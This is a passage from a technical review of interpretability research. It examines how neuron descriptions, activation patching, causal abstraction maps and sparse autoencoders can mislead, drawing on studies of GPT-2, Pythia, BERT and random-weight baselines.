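Huang and colleagues also doubt that English is precise enough to describe neurons. One description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A vague description is hard to refute because a generous judge can fit almost any activation to it. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language.

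### Checking descriptions against new inputs

A better test of a description is to use it to make new inputs and see whether the neuron responds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. The method first discards neurons whose highest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it groups the images that activate the neuron most and matches each group to phrases from a fixed list. An image generator then makes pictures from each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

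One neuron had two candidate descriptions, both based on its top-activating images, and those images alone could not rule out either one. Pictures made from the phrase "curly dense coat" activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures made from the other phrase, about small round beards, activated it only 26% of the time.

On ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the new method's average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method and 51% for a 2025 tool in which a language model writes the descriptions. This comparison favors the new method because Ji and colleagues compute the average, discard every description that falls below it, and then compute the average again on the rest. Without this verification step, their rate is 73%, which is still an improvement, but even before that step the method has discarded the neurons that are hardest to describe.

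The activation rate also measures only one kind of error. A neuron that responds to curly coats and a dozen other things can still score 98% for "curly dense coat", because the rate doesn't measure what else activates it. In Huang and colleagues' terms, Ji and colleagues test precision but not recall.

For language models, AI agents can now experiment on a neuron before describing it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used such agents on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. They checked the descriptions in three main ways:

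- **Detection.** Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token. After the researchers ablated the neuron, substituting these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
- **Input synthesis.** The judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

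The last result is impressive because a description that only summarized one dataset's quirks would be unlikely to beat every example in that dataset. Like the image test, though, this result can't show what the description leaves out.

The detection result is weaker than it sounds, partly because random text is easy to reject, as it was in the OpenAI scoring. A harder test would use near misses, such as "2001" for a neuron that responds to "2000". A low error rate can also mislead when strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it strongly and 5% of those that don't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

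The simulation test is the most demanding of the three, since it requires a prediction at every token and measures the effect on the model's output. But like loss recovered, it is an average, and it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify leaving out weak activations by showing that ablating the weakest 92.2% on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That figure is also an average, so the loss could have risen much more on a few tokens where a weak activation matters.

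A description of what activates a neuron can also be accurate and still omit what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activating inputs doesn't mention John, so someone reading it would probably think the two uses were unrelated.

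In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of each neuron's output. The chosen neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is good evidence that the whole selection process finds useful neurons, but it doesn't show how much the written descriptions contributed.

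### Are most neurons legible after all?

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project on neuron descriptions and later moved to Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. It argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence to the contrary.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons will store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If this is right, researchers learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron, and they have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can study the network.

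Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The essay attributes most of InceptionV1's illegible neurons to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

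The essay proposes that a neuron's role branches out as it learns. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

The main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, while 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure.

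Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, since it depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored and on what counts as one thing. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can also make a neuron's activations look less related than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which an automated tool had missed because it checked only earlier words.

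Understanding a neuron after tracing its history is different from being able to predict its behaviour from a description. The progression from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easy to follow, but nobody given the description "detects iy" would have predicted where it ended. The BERT results also call for caution, because annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The share of neurons that look coherent therefore means little unless we know what share of random directions would pass the same inspection.

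*Media Monitor* reports three critical replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked with Huang on the 2023 tests, thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

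The stakes are partly commercial. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Potts was responding to the essay, and the study by Tigges and colleagues, which Cammarata co-wrote, came out three weeks later. That study tests predictions, so "little more than a hunch" would be too harsh a verdict on the essay and the study together. The study doesn't contradict what Huang and colleagues found in 2023. It examined different models, and its descriptions came from agents that could run experiments. Huang and colleagues also counted every activation above zero, while Tigges and colleagues focus on the strongest 3% or so at each extreme and use random text for comparison.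 Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement. Running the 2023 tests on the new descriptions would show how much of the improvement remains.

Other work from November 2026 supports parts of the essay. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though the same neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that there is more need to compress information in a network's residual stream than in its neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

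Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they measure different things. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to say how the neurons together produced a particular answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives some idea of how much would remain to be explained. It takes the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a limit and measures how many neurons 23 models have to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises about twentyfold.

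The choice of text is as much of a problem for the new descriptions as it was for BERT. In a reply to both Goodfire publications, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this kind of work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet observed. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may be enough for many purposes, but anticipating such behaviour would require a description that also holds on text unlike anything in the collection that produced it. Neuron 221 shows how quickly a good description can fail on such text.

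## Patching that succeeds through a path the model does not use

Researchers also use patching, because a description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does. But a patch can change the model's behaviour exactly as predicted through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers often conclude from a successful patch that they have found where the model keeps the information, and they may be wrong.

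### Patching along one direction

Many researchers think that models store features as directions in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. To test a direction, they patch only the part of an activation that lies along it. Let a(A) and a(B) be a component's activations on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction with length 1. The projection p = v · a measures how far an activation extends along v. Patching from A into B gives

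patched activation = a(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) × v.

The patched activation has A's projection along v and otherwise matches B's. If v carries a feature, the model should treat B as if it had A's value of that feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can mislead. A layer has three coordinates, and its activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The output is coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B. Coordinate 1 differs between the inputs but is disconnected from the output. Coordinate 2 could change the output but is dormant, because it is zero on both inputs. Only coordinate 3 produces the difference in output between A and B.

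Suppose the proposed feature direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projection is √2 on A and 0 on B, so the patched activation is √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0). The output becomes 1, as predicted, although coordinate 3 is still zero. The projections differ because A and B differ in coordinate 1, and the patch puts half of that difference into coordinate 2.

Patching the other way works too. Going from B into A gives (1, −1, 1), and the output falls to 0. An experimenter who checked both directions of patching would conclude that v is sufficient for the behaviour and also necessary. Copying the coordinates separately reveals the problem:

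| Copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinates 1 and 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction v lies entirely within coordinates 1 and 2, yet copying both of them has no effect. Copying only part of what they contain does have an effect, because it gives coordinate 2 a value it doesn't have on either input.

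### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found it in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In Wang and colleagues' account of that task, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use the signal to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries this signal. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name.

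They searched the residual stream after layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, and the neurons of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much. In both places, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way.

The layer has 3,072 neurons, but it adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these disconnected dimensions and patched along what was left. (Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there they removed the part that three name mover heads ignore when choosing where to attend.)

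| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would mean that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name. The neuron direction behaves like v in the toy example. Patching along it has a sizeable effect, but patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in every version of the test. It is also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

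Makelov and colleagues measured the neuron direction's effect on new names, objects and places in a sentence template they hadn't used in training, so overfitting doesn't explain it. They also repeated the search using neurons with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction's existence therefore depends more on where the layer sits in the network than on anything its neurons learned. They expect such directions in most neuron layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

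Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Patching along one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why earlier researchers found that ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output weights of one layer, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. So a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. It may still be a good edit, since an edit is allowed to give the model a new path.

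### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the IOI measurements and got similar results, with the answer changing as intended in 4% of patches for the neurons and 70% for the residual stream. But they interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also criticized the use of the logit difference because it can fall by half while the behaviour stays the same, for example when a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%.

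That example is much more extreme than the GPT-2 result. The model's average logit difference was about 3.3, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as likely as the wrong one. If that difference fell by 46.7%, the right name would still be about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since models often spread a signal over several, and three such components together would change the answer. The effect is real, but anyone who had checked how often the answer changed would probably not have mistaken this direction for the main carrier of the signal.

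Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the factual recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that forces the answer "Rome" would pass, so the experiment provides little evidence about directions that work on facts outside the training set.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing a direction's disconnected part is a bad test, because it can reject a direction that everyone considers genuine. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. On input x, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3, which equals x. Coordinate 3 carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect.

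This figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the effect back to 100%, but the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also keeps 100%. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine one. So the test fails in this network with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

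The two sides disagree more deeply about what counts as the model's own path. Wu and colleagues point out that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have a part that is disconnected from the output. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about distributed representations. Both sides also accept that one can rewrite the toy network in rotated coordinates so that the illusory direction carries the input to the output.

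GPT-2's neurons could likewise contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out. Patching all the neurons would then have little effect, while patching along one direction would separate the signals. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because they found the same kind of direction with random weights. They also note that rotating away the illusion in a real model would mix neurons with the residual stream, even though different components of a model seem to do different jobs. These are good reasons to distrust the neuron direction, but they rely on a view about which components are natural units of explanation, and the patching results alone can't show whether that view is right.

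### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory behind distributed alignment search is causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models, in which each variable's value depends on the values of others. They require a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

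τ(network run under intervention i) = algorithm run under intervention ω(i).

In other words, changing the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Suppose the input is four symbols. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and finally whether these two answers agree. On AABC, the answers are yes and no, so the output is "no". On DEFF, they are no and yes, so the output is again "no". If we run the algorithm on AABC but take the second answer from DEFF, both answers are yes and the output becomes "yes".

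An experimenter can make the same swap in the network by patching the activations that supposedly hold the second answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In this example, the predicted output differs from the output on either original input, so the patch can't succeed by just copying the answer from DEFF. The interchange intervention is therefore a better test than the one on pairs of facts. Unlike causal scrubbing, it also intervenes on the algorithm itself.

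The patching score is still an average over the swaps the experimenter tried. Wu and colleagues say a score of 100% shows that the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under those swaps, and acknowledge that several different algorithms can pass the test.

### When the map can be anything

The experimenter also has to say which activations correspond to which step of the algorithm. A step's result may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates everything back. The rotation is an alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a map to be a rotation, or even linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

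They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer's activations are different for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
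- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs, the kind researchers usually test. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and produce activations that make the network give the same answer. The map then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

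The assumptions are fairly mild but not always true. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, but they note that the third can fail for some language models. The theorem also proves only that a perfect map exists, and training might not find it.

In their experiments, training often did. They trained a small network to compare pairs as just described. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two intermediate answers are no longer separately available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

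Sutter and colleagues then tried an IOI algorithm on Pythia language models. It first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, and also matched it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. But an algorithm for the comparison task that starts by copying the first item never got much above 50% with any map, and they suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.

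The non-linear maps did badly when the training and test sentences had no names in common, which exposed the problem. But Makelov and colleagues' neuron direction passed a similar test. Testing on new data is useful for catching a map that has memorized its examples, but it may miss a patch that opens an unused path in the same way on every input.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the model encodes its features linearly, and there is evidence that models encode some features in other ways. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general solution, but they recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. In the largest Pythia model they tested, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability as training went on. This inclined them to favour linear encoding,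 though they couldn't justify this formally. Linear maps also don't prevent the problem in GPT-2's neurons, because patching along one direction already uses about the simplest possible linear map.

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem much earlier. An early proposal held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. According to Geiger and colleagues, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this condition was too permissive. They suggest that generalization and prediction are the best way to study which mappings to allow.

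### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models using a ladder of causal questions due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns association, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the highest one counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Applied to refusals, the ladder looks like this:

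| Evidence | Supported claim | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusals | Refusal is decodable from the layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The intervention affects refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
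| On one prompt that got past the safeguards, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The highest rung is easier to reach with neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, while a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without treatment. The harder problem is deciding what to change and what to hold fixed. Reaching a higher rung doesn't help if several mechanisms predict the same result. The direction v in the three-coordinate example changes the output on a particular input exactly as predicted, so it would pass on any of the three rungs.

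For this reason, Joshi and colleagues also ask whether the evidence rules out the alternatives. A successful patch identifies one way to control the model, but patching other components might work equally well. The same applies to steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to change behavior, such as making a model more polite. To argue that the model itself uses this direction to represent politeness, researchers would need further evidence, such as that the direction works on other kinds of text, has specific effects, and combines sensibly with other interventions.

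Some researchers would reply that if a direction reliably prevents harmful answers, it may not matter whether the model normally uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of it is wrong. Joshi and colleagues answer that methods which work on a test set often fail elsewhere. Edited facts can revert when someone rephrases the question, and steering can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Understanding why a method works would help predict such failures. That understanding may not be worth the trouble for a one-off edit, but it matters more for a safeguard that has to work on untested inputs.

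Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour when the experiment had identified one set of components that affects it. The figure depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use to mean only that a probe can decode something. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology and don't claim that half of the findings are unreliable.

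### When an important part seems not to matter

Interventions can also make a component look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues found this when they ablated the name movers and backup heads took over. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds an extra 2 whenever the first one is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by only 1. If the experimenter holds the later head at its original activation, the drop is 3. Both results are correct. The drop of 1 is the effect of losing the head when the later head can compensate, and the drop of 3 is what the head normally contributes.

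Hu and colleagues call this self-repair and compare it with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role. An ablation can therefore overstate or understate a component's role, depending on how the rest of the system reacts.

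They propose six principles for getting from such experiments to a mechanism. Researchers should show that the model uses the information, what role each component plays, and how the components depend on each other. They should also consider:

- **Measurement.** Ask how much the result depends on the way it was measured. The same patch on GPT-2's neurons had an effect of 46.7% or 4.2%, depending on the measure.
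- **Unit of explanation.** Treat the choice of neurons, directions, heads or circuits as a hypothesis. Wu and colleagues got an accuracy of 0% when they looked for the name-order signal in any single head of layer 8, but about 48% in the combined output of the layer's heads.
- **Stability.** Check what stays the same across conditions and across separately trained networks. The individual heads in a circuit may change during training while the algorithm they carry out stays much the same.

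Researchers can take up these questions in any order, and a later result may force them to reconsider an earlier answer. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, so two careful people could apply them and still disagree about GPT-2's neurons. But they do call for experiments on the model's internals as well as its final answer. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues traced the signal back to the S-inhibition heads that write it and forward to the name movers that read it. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than the fact that the patch changed 74.8% of answers.

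## Explanations found in untrained networks

Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed GPT-2's answers even after they gave the neurons random weights, and Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to random networks that couldn't do the task. Researchers can check almost any interpretability method the same way, by running the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. If the method still produces an explanation, a similar explanation of a trained network may reflect little of what that network learned.

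### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. If a map stays the same no matter what the weights are, it can't describe what the network has learned.

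Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights one block at a time, starting from the output layer, until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomized only one layer. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout.

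With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values and so reproduce part of the image. But the signs, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, became scrambled almost immediately, and someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

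Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images and could only guess on new ones, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and the two looked very similar.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favors noisy methods. Two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well on the test.

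They also pointed out that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should ignore the grass before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the classifier better than the gradient methods.

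The point about lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when every layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a possible reason. In a photo of a single bird, there may be little to highlight except the bird, whatever the network has learned. In the paper's experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to identify one or the other. On these images guided backpropagation passed the test, with maps that differed visibly between the trained networks and a random one. Failing the test on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method ignores the network on every dataset.

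### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
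- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, based on examples. It then saw text with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. A randomized model still gives the word "tasks" the same input vector every time, whereas the control doesn't. That consistency seems to be enough to produce features that a language model can describe.

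The trained and randomized models had different kinds of features. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share p of its activation that fell on each token, then the entropy, −Σ p log p. This is zero when a feature responds to a single token and higher when it responds to many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the randomized models. One feature from the randomized models responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Its automated description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

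A random network can preserve structure in its inputs. Suppose each activation is a mixture of a few concepts out of many, x = Dz, where z is a list of concept strengths, mostly zeros, and D holds a direction for each concept. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z the same, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, a small random network's outputs were nearly as easy to compress into a few features when its inputs were structureless noise as when they had structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

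They claim that a high average score can't establish that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models. They don't conclude that the autoencoders find nothing. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title fits the evidence better. The scores of trained and randomized models also don't overlap in every case. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and earlier researchers had found clear differences for one-layer transformers and for models trained on chess.

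### Random parts inside the autoencoder

The reverse experiment keeps the trained language model and makes part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the active features' directions together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

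The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to recognize a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
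|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize this by saying that random baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines does well on everything. Across all models and layers tested, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of significance in the other 19 is weak evidence that training made no difference.

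The milder baseline is also less random than it sounds, because it leaves the autoencoder plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Automated descriptions gave a similar result, with the milder baseline scoring 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90. But these scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so training the encoder seems to matter a great deal on this measure.

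A separate experiment supports the paper's doubts about reconstruction more strongly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The average error was reasonably low because the rare features contributed little to it.

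### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals were significantly related to the task. The researchers had tested a large number of spots separately, and at a 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests will pass by chance when there is nothing to find. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, removes most of these false positives.

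*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over a sentence and split them into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, but the researchers had deliberately left out the correction and did not expect these correlations to survive it.

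Other effects are too large to be flukes. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, and these results would survive any correction for multiple tests. But when probes were also trained on 100 random versions of the model, no layer of the trained BERT could be statistically distinguished from the random versions. A random network's activations probably still depend on which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" reveals a lot about sentiment.

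The comparison uses a simple p-value. If B random networks give B scores, then

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes little compute for probes, but for sparse autoencoders it would mean training a new autoencoder on each random network.

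*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed or the sample of data, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
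- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a probe shows that a concept is decodable, and researchers report that the network computes it.

The salmon is an example of the first. The random BERT is an example of both the first and the last, because even a probe that really does predict sentiment doesn't show what the network learned.

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. The quality of an explanation e is then its expected error,

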